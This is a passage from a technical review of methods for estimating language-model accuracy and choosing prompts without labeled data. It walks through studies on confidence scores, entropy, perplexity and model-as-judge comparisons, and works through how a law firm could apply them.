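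On MMLU, average past accuracy was the best predictor for three of the four models, including the two OPT models, which did little better than guessing. The exception was LLaMA-13B, which scored 45.5%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. For this model, average past accuracy was off by 9.9 points and mean confidence by 5.1, and the full profile was only 0.1 points better than mean confidence. Mean confidence was also the best method for LLaMA-13B on the other multiple-choice tests.

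Attempts to correct the confidences had mixed results. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant, chosen here so that average confidence matches accuracy on the calibration tasks. On MMLU, it reduced the error of mean confidence from 8.4 to 3.9 points for OPT-6.7B but raised it from 5.1 to 14.1 for LLaMA-13B.

ATC was the worst method in every setting, with errors of 20 to 38 points. Fu and colleagues fitted a threshold on each calibration dataset, applied it to the target, and averaged the estimates. Garg and colleagues had found small errors, but mostly in easier tests where the target had the same classes as the calibration data.

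With boosted trees and OPT-13B on the other multiple-choice tests, increasing the number of unlabeled questions from 200 to 1,000 reduced the error from 3.9 to 2.6 points. The firm already has 1,000 questions, so it would only need to run the model on them to get this benefit. The same profiles were much less useful for choosing between prompts.

None of the four models was instruction-tuned. Fu and colleagues excluded tuned models because their training data might overlap with the test datasets, and they also warned that tuning might damage calibration. The models a law firm would use today have all had post-training, and many are available only as online services. *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* (2024) addresses the same problem for such services, with methods that need no access to the model's internals.

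### AEBench and sampling noise

Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods on a newer, instruction-tuned model, Llama-3-8B, in *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, AEBench, has seven datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions and three in which the model extracts an answer from a passage. They scored the extracted answers by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

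In the main experiment, the calibration and target questions come from the same dataset. The average errors over the ten datasets were:

| Method | MAE (points) |
|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 28.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 19.2 |
| ATC | 4.4 |
| Linear regression on the confidence profile | 3.9 |
| Average past accuracy | 3.5 |
| Linear regression on entropy | 3.4 |
| Best of 120 combinations of features | 3.4 |

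The error of 3.4 points is only slightly lower than the error from predicting the average past accuracy. That baseline gives the same prediction for every subset of a dataset. If the subsets are random samples, its error is just the sampling noise in their accuracies.

The paper does not give the size of the subsets, but the baseline's error is what chance alone would produce in subsets of roughly 100 questions. On the seven datasets with right-or-wrong scores, the baseline's error was 3.7 points. By the formula for sampling error, random subsets of 100 questions would differ from the dataset's overall accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and subsets of 1,000 questions by only about 1.2 points.

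An estimator could still beat the baseline by detecting which subsets happened to contain harder questions. Entropy did this to some extent on CosmosQA, a test of commonsense reading comprehension, where it reduced the error from 3.4 to 2.3 points, but on MMLU it increased the error from 3.2 to 3.6. The average improvement over all ten datasets was 0.1 points, so the main experiment gives little evidence that these scores can predict accuracy.

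Mean confidence was far too low on the three datasets with extracted answers, so its large errors there cannot be due to overconfidence, the explanation Hu and colleagues give. On SQuAD, the model's recall was 94.4% and mean confidence was off by 67.7 points. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so it must have averaged about 27%. The same reasoning gives about 28% and 27% on the other two datasets, where recall was 70.6% and 65.6%. Mean confidence was therefore almost the same on all three, although recall differed by up to 29 points. The confidence score was a log-likelihood that Hu and colleagues had rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and rescaling does not make it a probability of being correct.

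### Transfers between datasets

Hu and colleagues also fitted the estimators on one dataset and tested them on another, which is closer to the firm's problem. They report the smallest error that any method achieved for each pair. The largest increases over the same-dataset results were about 740%, from CosmosQA to a test on text summaries and from SQuAD to TriviaQA Wikipedia, a set of trivia questions with passages from Wikipedia. Some of the other transfers worked well:

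| Calibration dataset → target | Difference in true score (points) | Smallest error (points) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU → CosmosQA | 24.4 | 3.0 | ATC |
| CosmosQA → MMLU | 24.4 | 3.7 | ATC |
| HellaSwag → MMLU | 12.9 | 3.2 | Linear regression on an uncertainty score |
| CosmosQA → IMDB movie reviews | 20.0 | 13.1 | Linear regression on margin |
| CosmosQA → summaries | 25.0 | 24.9 | Boosted trees on word frequencies |
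| SQuAD → TriviaQA Wikipedia | 28.8 | 26.2 | Linear regression on entropy |

The second column is roughly the error the firm would make by assuming the old accuracy still applies. ATC removed nearly all of this error between MMLU and CosmosQA, so the token probabilities did carry information about accuracy from one task to the other. The best method was no better than that assumption when going from CosmosQA to the summaries. It was only slightly better from SQuAD to TriviaQA Wikipedia, even though both tasks involve extracting answers from passages.

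These figures are optimistic because the choice of method for each pair depended on the target's labels. Linear regression gave the smallest error in 20 transfers and ATC in 8. When the calibration data were the summaries, average past accuracy gave the smallest error in five of the six transfers. The firm would have to choose one method in advance, and it couldn't tell from its unlabeled questions whether its case resembled MMLU and CosmosQA or SQuAD and TriviaQA.

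ATC's success on some of these pairs also contrasts with its errors of 20 to 38 points in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Neither study isolates the cause of this difference, but they used different models, and one fitted the threshold on a single dataset while the other averaged over many.

### Correctness discriminators

Another way to use labels is to train a second model to judge the first one's answers. *Predicting generalization performance with correctness discriminators* (Yao and Koller, 2023) did this for models that label the parts of speech in a sentence, parse its grammatical structure, or translate it into a formal language. Each sentence has a single correct output, so alternative wordings are not a problem.

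Yao and Koller's discriminator takes a sentence and the model's output, and classifies the output as correct or incorrect. Training it requires examples of both kinds, but a fully trained model makes almost no mistakes on its training data. They therefore saved copies of the model at earlier stages of training and collected those copies' mistakes. They then trained five discriminators with different random seeds. The share of outputs that at least one discriminator accepts is an upper bound on accuracy, and the share that all five accept is a lower bound. If at least one accepts 820 of 1,000 answers and all five accept 640, the predicted range is 64% to 82%.

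With discriminators based on the language model T5, the true accuracy was within the range on 9 of 10 test sets. With another language model, RoBERTa, it was within the range on 8 of 10. The misses were half a point or less. The width of the range varied widely:

| Test set | True accuracy | Range (T5) | Mean confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS (new sentence structures) | 91.4% | 90.2–92.1% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
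| CFQ, first split (new combinations of familiar parts) | 57.8% | 56.0–70.0% | 82.5% | 73.0% |
| Grammatical structure of news text | 37.6% | 24.6–64.2% | 52.4% | 34.0% |

Averaging the five T5 discriminators' predictions gave a mean error of 3.3 points over the ten test sets, compared with 9.5 for ATC and 19.5 for mean confidence.

The ranges measure how much five similar discriminators disagree and are not confidence intervals. If all five accept the same kind of wrong answer, both bounds are too high. The discriminators also learned from labels for the same task, so the experiments test new kinds of sentences, not new tasks. The method needs the model's candidate outputs from earlier stages of training, so the firm could not apply it in this form to a closed commercial model.

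### Evidence from newer models

More recent studies have mostly measured how well token probabilities rank single answers, or how well calibrated they are. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compared average token log-probability with a classifier that predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer it correctly. The classifier learned from 1,000 labeled questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, its average AUROC was 0.66 on other MMLU-Pro questions and 0.55, barely better than guessing, on trivia questions. Log-probability, which needs no training, separated right answers from wrong ones better on both, with average AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.78.

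The level of confidence appears to be less stable. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes modern language models as generally overconfident when they classify text from a few worked examples. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* tested a correction that adjusts token probabilities using agreement between repeated answers. Fitting the correction on one set of mathematics problems and applying it to another made the probabilities less well calibrated. The paper suggests that the relation between token probability and agreement varies between datasets.

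*Operadic consistency* (2026) predicted whole-dataset accuracy for twelve newer models with a mean error of 3.0 points, but it used a consistency signal and held out models instead of datasets. Holding out models in this way requires the other models' accuracies on the target dataset, and therefore that dataset's labels.

### When the calibration tasks resemble the target

Fu and colleagues predicted accuracy on MMLU subjects only from other MMLU subjects. The subjects all have the same four-option format and questions from similar exams. If a model is overconfident by about the same amount throughout MMLU, an estimator can learn that amount from some subjects and apply it to the rest. The resulting error does not show whether the correction would also work for free-text questions from a law firm. In AEBench, estimators that were off by 3 or 4 points within a dataset were sometimes off by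 25 on another.

Similar datasets can also make an uninformative estimator look accurate. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) studied models that classified Amazon reviews as positive, neutral or negative in 15 product categories. Accuracy averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between categories. Predicting 70% for every category would therefore have an MAE of only about 1.2 points, but it would not show which categories were harder.

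Rammouz and colleagues trained or prompted a second model to predict errors, then ranked the categories by the predicted number of errors. Most rank correlations with the true order were close to zero, and the best method averaged 0.39. They repeated the test with models that detected offensive tweets from 15 U.S. cities, where the standard deviation was 2.8 points. The best method's average correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.25 for ranking by GPT-4o-mini's mean confidence. The rankings improved further when they artificially widened the gaps in accuracy.

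An MAE from a held-out-dataset experiment therefore needs to be compared with both the error from predicting average past accuracy on the same datasets and the estimator's error when the calibration data come from a different source. The firm could make both comparisons with its old matters. If it has labeled answers from several practice areas, it can hold out one whole area at a time instead of a random fifth of the questions. If the estimator can't predict accuracy on litigation questions from contracts and tax questions, the firm has little reason to trust it on questions that differ even more.

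## Prompt-comparison experiments: choosing a prompt without labels

Suppose the firm's lawyers have written 20 prompts for the same model and the same 1,000 questions. To choose one, the firm only needs to know which is best, not how accurate any of them is.

Choosing between prompts is in one way easier than estimating their accuracy, because a bias that all the prompts share cancels out. Suppose two prompts have accuracies of 70% and 73%, and the model is overconfident by 20 points under both. Its average confidence is then 90% and 93%, so the better prompt still has the higher confidence. But prompts often differ in accuracy by only a few points, so a small difference in the bias can reverse the order. If the model is overconfident by 25 points under the weaker prompt, its average confidence there rises to 95%, and choosing by confidence selects the wrong prompt.

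Small differences between prompts are hard to detect even with labels. If exactly one of the two prompts gives a correct answer on 15% of the questions, the difference measured on 100 labeled questions has a standard error of 3.9 points, and the better prompt scores higher only about 78% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take about 660 labels. A small labeled sample is therefore a weaker alternative to a label-free score when the firm is comparing prompts than when it wants to know the accuracy itself.

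### Mutual information

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, scored each prompt by the mutual information between the question and the model's answer. Let pᵢ be the model's probabilities over the possible answers to question i, and let H be entropy. The score is

I = H((1/m) Σ pᵢ) − (1/m) Σ H(pᵢ).

The score is high when the model is confident about each question but gives different answers to different questions. For example, suppose the firm asks whether each of four contract clauses is enforceable, and the model gives "yes" these probabilities:

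| | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | H(mean p) | Mean H(p) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Prompt B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

Average confidence is higher for prompt B (0.95 against 0.90), although the model answers "yes" to everything under that prompt. Mutual information is higher for prompt A, but prompt A may still be less accurate. If all four clauses are enforceable, prompt B is right every time and prompt A half the time. Prompt A's mutual information would also stay the same if the model swapped "yes" and "no" on every clause.

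Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 prompt templates for each of eight datasets and computed the score from 500 unlabeled questions per dataset. With the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), the highest-scoring template closed, on average, 90% of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best template's. For example, if the average were 60% and the best 70%, the chosen template would reach 69%. The highest-scoring template was the best one on three of the eight datasets. When only a few examples were available, choosing by the score also led to better templates than choosing by accuracy on the same examples with labels.

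The method was less reliable with smaller models and on tasks where no template worked well. On a test of word meanings, the template it chose for GPT-3 scored 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

### Entropy of the predicted labels

When a prompt contains worked examples, their order also affects accuracy. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that some orders of the same four examples gave over 85% accuracy at classifying movie reviews, while others did little better than guessing. Under most of the bad orders, the model gave one label far too often.

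Their main score, global entropy, detects this. The score is −Σ sᵥ log sᵥ, where sᵥ is the share of questions to which the model gives label v. In the example above, it is 0.693 for prompt A and 0 for prompt B. Global entropy doesn't depend on how confident the model is, so a prompt with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.45 would also score 0.693, although its mutual information is only 0.005.

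Lu and colleagues also tried local entropy, the average entropy of the individual answers. They preferred prompts with high local entropy, reasoning that a model that is very confident about everything is probably malfunctioning. Mutual information, by contrast, is higher when local entropy is low, other things being equal. They computed both scores on questions the model had generated, so they didn't even need unlabeled questions from the task.

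Across eleven classification tasks, choosing the four example orders with the highest global entropy raised accuracy by 13% in relative terms. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy was 80.6% for the average order, 81.7% for the chosen four and 84.2% for the four that turned out to be best, so the method achieved 29% of the gain that the best four would have given. With five smaller models, it achieved 40% to 65%.

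### Perplexity of the prompt

In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) used only how predictable the prompt was to the model, not the model's answers. They measured this with perplexity, exp(−(1/n) Σ log pₜ), where pₜ is the model's probability for token t of the prompt and question, and n is the number of tokens. They hypothesized that a model performs better with wording that resembles its training data, and such wording should have low perplexity.

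On some tasks, prompts with lower perplexity tended to give higher accuracy. When OPT-175B, a model from Meta, sorted news articles by topic, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77. On movie reviews, the correlation was slightly positive.

Over seven classification tasks, the three prompts with the lowest perplexity had a higher average accuracy than the hand-written prompts, by 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 points for Bloom, another large model. The results for single tasks ranged from a gain of 10.2 points to a loss of 12.5.

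Gonen and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the best prompt, but their figures set an upper limit on how much of the gap between the average prompt and the best one can be closed by choosing low-perplexity prompts. With OPT, the low-perplexity prompts were 5.0 points better than the average of all candidates, and the more accurate half of the candidates was 7.4 points better. The best prompt must be at least as good as the average of that half, so the low-perplexity prompts closed at most 68% of the gap. The same calculation for Bloom gives at most 91%.

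### Why the results differ so much

Fu and colleagues used their boosted trees, which predict accuracy from a confidence profile, to choose prompts for each dataset. The chosen prompt beat the average in 7 of 12 settings, but its gain over the average was only 15.6% of the best prompt's gain.

| Study | Score | Models | What varied | Share of the distance from average to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
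| Sorensen and colleagues | Mutual information | GPT-3 175B | 20 hand-written templates | 90% |
| Lu and colleagues | Global entropy | GPT-3 175B | Order of examples | 29% (to the best four) |
| Lu and colleagues | Global entropy | Five models, 0.1B to 2.7B | Order of examples | 40–65% (to the best four) |
| Gonen and colleagues | Perplexity | OPT-175B, Bloom | Wording | At most 68% and 91% |
| Fu and colleagues | Confidence profile | OPT and LLaMA, 7B to 13B | Mostly the choice of examples | 15.6% |

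Model size may be part of the explanation, since mutual information worked best on the largest models and Fu and colleagues tested none above 13 billion parameters. It can't be all of it, because global entropy covered a larger share of the distance on small models than on GPT-3 175B.

The two studies also used different kinds of candidate prompts. Sorensen and colleagues made their templates as varied as possible, including exam questions, conversations between friends and Python code. Fu and colleagues mostly kept the template fixed and drew different worked examples at random, which probably produced fewer prompts with obvious defects.

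Part of the gap to the best prompt may also have been luck. If 30 prompts all have a true accuracy of 40% and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 10 points above the average on a test of 100 questions, the size of some MMLU subjects. With 20 prompts and 500 questions, as in Sorensen and colleagues' experiments, the gap would be about 4 points. Both gaps are smaller in practice because real prompts tend to fail on the same questions, but a label-free score is unlikely to predict the part that is due to luck.

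The score may matter most, because a confidence profile leaves out which answers the model gave. In the example with four clauses, prompt B's profile contains only values of 0.95 and looks better than prompt A's. The trees also learned from accuracies on many datasets, and the differences between datasets may have hidden the smaller differences between prompts. No experiment has separated these causes.

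Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, made the scores easier to compare by testing them on the same 13 datasets, with 100 prompts for each. No score was best on every dataset. Perplexity and local entropy chose worse-than-average prompts. Global entropy was the best existing score overall, but it did poorly when the correct labels were unevenly distributed, as expected of a score that rewards balanced answers.

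Prompts chosen with global entropy had an average F1 of 0.597, compared with 0.680 for the best prompts. Yang and colleagues report this as 88% of the best, but that ratio is not comparable with the shares in the table. If the average prompt scored 60% and the best 68%, a prompt chosen at random would also reach 88% of the best on average, while covering none of the distance between the average prompt and the best one.

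Dividing each answer's probability by its average over all questions also improved prompt selection by mutual information. This correction offsets a general bias toward one answer. Using the corrected probabilities both to choose the prompt and to answer the questions raised F1 to 0.676.

### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Most of these results come from models without instruction tuning. *Zero-Label Prompt Selection* (Liao, Zheng and Yang, 2022) is an early exception. It used T0, a model trained to follow prompts for many tasks. The method combined the answers from all candidate prompts into provisional labels, then chose the prompt whose answers matched these labels most often. On one test of logical inference, the chosen prompt reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the average prompt. On three others, the gains were between 1 and 2 points.

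*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) found that instruction tuning improved average accuracy in 9 of 10 comparisons but did not consistently reduce models' sensitivity to how the answer options were labeled. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that example order still matters and that an order that works well everywhere is hard to find.

Perplexity appears to be a poor way to choose prompts for these models. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each user request in a set and tested seven chat models on them. Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate against a GPT-4 model was 54.9% with the best wording of each request and 9.4% with the worst. Neither perplexity nor the model's internal states reliably predicted which wordings would do badly. The models also ranked the wordings differently, so the firm would have to repeat its comparison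 after changing models.

Mutual information and entropy have a more basic problem when a model reasons before it answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the first token of the response then no longer reliably gives the answer's probability. It instead lets the model write its reasoning, appends a phrase that calls for the answer, and reads the probabilities there. By that point, however, the reasoning may have settled the answer. If the model's chosen answer to each question has a probability close to 1, the average entropy is close to zero under every prompt, and mutual information reduces to global entropy. Mutual information can still detect a prompt that always produces the same answer, but it no longer measures the model's doubt about individual questions.

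The firm could instead sample several responses and measure how often they agree, but a prompt can also make a model consistently wrong. *GLaPE* (2024) gives an example in which a prompt produced the same wrong answer in 70% of responses, and adjusts each prompt's score by comparing it with other prompts. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. In two families of frontier models tested on financial questions, 60% of wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8. These errors cancel out in a comparison of two prompts only if both prompts produce them.

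Consistency can still be a useful training signal. When GPT-4.1-mini's responses agree on an answer, *MILES* (2026) treats that answer as correct and uses it to learn which instructions to give the model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, removing the wrong answers from this training data made no measurable difference, but the competition has only 30 problems, so a modest difference would be hard to detect.

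### Using a model as the judge

Several recent methods give a language model the outputs of two prompts and ask which outputs are better. In *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model rewrites the prompt and keeps the new version if it judges the new outputs to be better. The method needs as few as three questions. It achieved comparable or better results than existing methods at 1.1% to 5.6% of their cost. *UPA* (2026) searches a tree of possible prompts and estimates each prompt's strength from many noisy comparisons.

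*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice as a tournament. The program repeatedly picks two prompts whose comparison would be informative, has the judge compare their outputs on a batch of questions, and records the wins. It also generates variants of the leading prompt. Finally, it chooses the prompt that beats the most other prompts.

With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as both the model and the judge, this method had the highest accuracy of the label-free methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On a task about detecting false statements, it scored 94.2%, compared with 76.6% without a special prompt. On two tasks, the chosen prompt was worse than no special prompt.

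The judge's reliability matters most where the prompts lead to different answers. If prompt 1 alone is right on a share d₁ of the questions, prompt 2 alone is right on a share d₂, and the judge picks the right answer with probability r in either case, then prompt 1's expected lead on these questions is

(2r − 1)(d₁ − d₂).

Suppose the model answers 90 of the firm's 1,000 questions correctly only with prompt 1, and another 60 only with prompt 2. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, prompt 1 has an expected lead of 24 questions. With a judge that is right 55% of the time, the expected lead is 3, and random judging errors typically move the measured lead by about 12.

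This happened on a task about identifying geometric shapes, where the Llama judge was only slightly better than chance. Wu and colleagues gave the program 20 prompts, and its top-ranked prompt stayed between sixth and eighth in true accuracy. With a hypothetical judge that always preferred the more accurate prompt, the program found the best one within four rounds. Replacing Llama with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge made the comparisons much more accurate and led to better prompts.

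Label-free selection can therefore still help with instruction-tuned models, but this evidence supports judges more than the older probability scores, which Wu and colleagues did not include in their comparison. It also provides little evidence about reasoning models, since neither Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct nor GPT-4.1-mini is one. The firm could test a judge on questions from its old matters where two prompts gave different answers and a lawyer found only one answer correct. If the judge picks the correct answer only 55% of the time, its choices among the 20 prompts are of little use.

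## Transfer experiments: token entropy in long answers and conversations

The law firm's questions call for long answers. A model that reasons its way to a filing deadline may write 500 tokens, each drawn from its own set of probabilities. An estimator has to reduce all of these to a few numbers, and the relation between those numbers and correctness has to carry over from the calibration tasks to the target task. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro ran the largest test of whether it does. Their method, Entropy Sentinel, has four steps:

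1. At each token, compute the entropy over the 20 most likely next tokens.
2. Summarize each answer in 17 statistics.
3. Train a small classifier on the calibration tasks to predict from these statistics whether an answer is correct.
4. Average the predicted probabilities over the target task.

Commercial services that return token probabilities give at most 20 per token, but using the whole vocabulary instead typically changed a statistic's AUROC by only about 0.002.

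Ten of the 17 statistics describe how the entropies are distributed within the answer: their mean, standard deviation, maximum, five percentiles and two measures of shape. Another is their sum, and the other six come from the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote. The mean alone could obscure a few uncertain tokens in a long answer. If the model is nearly certain of 490 tokens, with an entropy of 0.15 each, and unsure of ten, with 1.03 each, those ten raise the mean only from 0.15 to 0.17, although one of them may be where the model chose the wrong statute.

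No statistic was best in every case. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, the 10th percentile of token entropy best separated right answers from wrong ones on MATH (competition problems), with an AUROC of 0.82. On GSM8K (grade-school word problems), the sum of token entropy was best, at 0.76. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH, the summed negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.91, but dividing it by the number of tokens lowered this to 0.41. Much of the signal therefore came from length, since wrong answers tended to be longer. The experiment's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have contributed to this pattern, because an answer cut off before its conclusion is both long and wrong.

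### Predicting eight benchmarks from two

The test used ten science and mathematics benchmarks and nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning and gave a free-form final answer. A language model graded each answer against the reference, and its grades matched human judgment on 99% of 1,000 answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained classifiers on each of the 385 possible sets of one to four benchmarks and predicted accuracy on the remaining benchmarks.

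They chose two of these sets in advance for closer study. One combined GSM8K with the olympiad-level problems of OlympiadBench, to cover the widest range of difficulty. The other combined MATH and SciBench, two benchmarks of middling difficulty. The classifier was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It used only the ten statistics of the entropy distribution. The last column converts the errors with GSM8K and OlympiadBench into numbers of labels, using the earlier formula and assuming a true accuracy of 70%.

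| Model | MAE, GSM8K + OlympiadBench (points) | Correlation | MAE, MATH + SciBench (points) | Correlation | Equivalent labels, first set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 3 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.99 | 149 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 | 0.98 | 12 | 0.94 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7 | 0.98 | 13 | 0.98 | 27 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 0.97 | 13 | 0.93 | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 0.93 | 13 | 0.98 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 0.97 | 13 | 0.98 | 21 |
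| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 0.98 | 14 | 0.98 | 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 0.90 | 17 | 0.84 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 0.83 | 19 | 0.94 | 6 |

The median model's estimate was as accurate as one made from 21 labels, which would cost the firm $21,000. Phi-3.5-Mini's was as accurate as one made from somewhere between 109 and 214 labels. The range is wide because its MAE was rounded to 3 points.

The correlations look better than the errors because a constant bias doesn't affect a correlation. With MATH and SciBench as calibration tasks, the estimates for Gemma 3 4B had a correlation of 0.98 with true accuracy but were off by 14 points on average. The firm could use estimates like these to find the practice areas where the model is least accurate, but not to determine how often it is wrong in them.

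The benchmarks also differ greatly in difficulty, which makes them easier to rank. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy was 11% on LiveMathBench and must have been above 64% on GSM8K, given the figures for the sets that include it. Accuracy varied much less across the product categories that Rammouz and colleagues tried to rank. The spread across the firm's practice areas would probably be somewhere between the two, judging by the 29-point spread between fields of law in *Legal Research Bench*.

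### The difficulty of the calibration tasks

With a single calibration benchmark, the median MAE was 20 to 27 points depending on the model, which is about as accurate as estimating accuracy from two or three labeled examples. It fell to between 9 and 21 points with two benchmarks and to between 6 and 16 with four.

The choice of calibration benchmarks mattered as much as their number. Calibrating on GSM8K and OlympiadBench gave a median error of 8.7 points, while the worst set of four benchmarks, all hard, gave 19.1. Among sets of three, the error was lowest when the models had answered about 40% to 65% of the calibration questions correctly, and it rose when the questions were much easier or harder.

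Memoli Buffa and Del Corro attribute this to what the classifier has a chance to learn. Hard benchmarks contain few confident successes, and easy ones contain few uncertain failures. An invented example with two tasks of 1,000 answers each shows the effect:

| | Low-entropy answers | Of these, correct | High-entropy answers | Of these, correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 100 | 50 | 900 | 90 | 14% |
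| Easy task | 900 | 810 | 100 | 50 | 86% |

A classifier trained on the hard task learns that low-entropy answers are right 50% of the time and high-entropy ones 10%. Applied to the easy task, it predicts an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 46%, which is 40 points too low. A classifier trained on the easy task would overestimate accuracy on the hard task by 40 points. Training on both tasks gives rates of 86% for low-entropy answers and 14% for high-entropy ones. The estimates then become 79% for the easy task and 21% for the hard one, each off by 7 points.

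The firm should therefore calibrate on routine questions that the model usually gets right as well as the difficult matters that its partners remember best. The published result for GSM8K and OlympiadBench is a somewhat optimistic guide to what to expect, because that pair was the best of all 45 possible pairs.

Changing the classifier's type, statistics or calibration mattered much less, moving the median error by at most about 3.5 points.

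### Why more questions would not help

The classifier's ability to rank single answers was nearly unrelated to its error on whole benchmarks, because random errors in its predictions cancel in the average. Such errors can't explain the 7 to 15 points of error that remained for eight of the nine models, since benchmarks with hundreds of questions would have averaged most of them away. The remaining errors must be largely shared by the answers within a benchmark, so the firm would have the same problem with 10,000 questions as with 1,000.

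### One threshold instead of a classifier

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tried average thresholded confidence (ATC) on each of the 17 statistics. With entropy, ATC counts the answers below the threshold instead of above it. The table shows median errors, in points.

| Method | All 385 calibration sets | GSM8K + OlympiadBench | MATH + SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC, maximum entropy | 8 | 9 | 8 |
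| ATC, summed negative log-likelihood | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| ATC, summed entropy | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Random forest | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| ATC, mean entropy | 15 | 14 | 17 |
| ATC, average negative log-likelihood | 17 | 15 | 22 |

A threshold on the maximum entropy matched the random forest on the forest's best calibration set and beat it on the others. But for Phi-3.5-Mini, the forest did better, with an error of 3 points compared with 6 for the threshold.

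The invented example suggests why ATC depends less than a classifier on the choice of calibration tasks. A classifier applies the success rates it learned to the new task, even though those rates change with difficulty, while ATC reuses only the threshold. When ATC is fitted on the hard task, 140 answers have to pass the threshold: all 100 with low entropy and 40 of the 900 with high entropy. If entropies are spread the same way within each group on the easy task, about 904 answers pass there. ATC therefore estimates 90% accuracy, which is only 4 points too high, whereas the classifier's estimate was 40 points too low.

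However, the firm would have to choose a statistic without knowing the target's accuracy, and average negative log-likelihood (the logarithm of perplexity) had about twice the error of the best statistics. The three best statistics also tend to grow with the length of an answer. Even the maximum does, because more tokens give more chances of a high value. Some of ATC's success may therefore come from counting short answers, and the study did not compare it with a threshold on length alone.

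### Why ATC failed on short answers

In Fu and colleagues' experiments with short answers, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 20 to 38 points. Confidence levels must have changed between datasets or prompts without a matching change in accuracy. If the confidence scores had only been uninformative, with a similar distribution on every dataset, ATC would have been roughly as accurate as predicting the average past accuracy. For OPT-6.7B on MMLU, that would have meant an error of about 3.5 points instead of 24.5.

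Differences in format can cause this. The normalized probability of the chosen option is at least 0.5 when there are two options, but can be as low as 0.2 when there are five. A threshold of 0.45 fitted on five-option questions would therefore count every answer to a two-option question as correct. Length partly reflects how hard the problem was for the model when answers are long, but in answers of a few words it is more likely to reflect whether the question asks for a name, a date or a phrase. A summed log-likelihood, which depends on length, is therefore a poor guide across datasets with such short answers.

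Averaging the estimates from separate calibration datasets would have biased the result upward. When true accuracy is 27%, a badly placed threshold can overestimate it by as much as 73 points but underestimate it by at most 27. In five of the 12 settings, ATC's error was larger than the model's average score, which can happen only if it overestimated accuracy on some datasets.

Their models also had no instruction tuning, and in such models lower entropy is a less reliable sign of a correct answer. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a model can become more certain without becoming more correct. Suppose a model gives four possible answers a probability of 0.25 each and, after a step of reasoning, gives one of them 0.85 and the other three 0.05 each. The entropy of the answer falls from 1.39 to 0.59 whichever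 answer the model favors. If it favors a wrong one, the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Entropy is informative about correctness only if, on average, the steps that lower it also raise the probability of the correct answer.

They tested this on 16 open models by stopping the reasoning at several points and sampling completions to estimate the probability of each final answer. They then correlated the entropy of the answer with −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the correct answer tends to become more probable as the model becomes more certain. On GSM8K, the correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was −0.32 before instruction tuning and 0.76 after it, but Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.78 without tuning. On MATH, the correlation was close to zero for two tuned models with 3 billion parameters, which Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues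 attribute to the problems being too hard for the models.

*Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) used token entropy within single answers to decide when a model could stop reasoning, which saved 25% to 50% of the computation while maintaining accuracy.

### Conversations scored by another model

Many of the firm's lawyers would use a model by chatting with it, and most chat responses have no answer key, even in principle. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested this case on WildBench, which contains requests from real chatbot users in 11 categories. They used 1,300 conversation turns, about 118 per category. GPT-5.4-Mini scored each response from 1 to 10, and they trained a random forest to predict the scores from the entropy statistics. They held out one category at a time and trained on the other ten.

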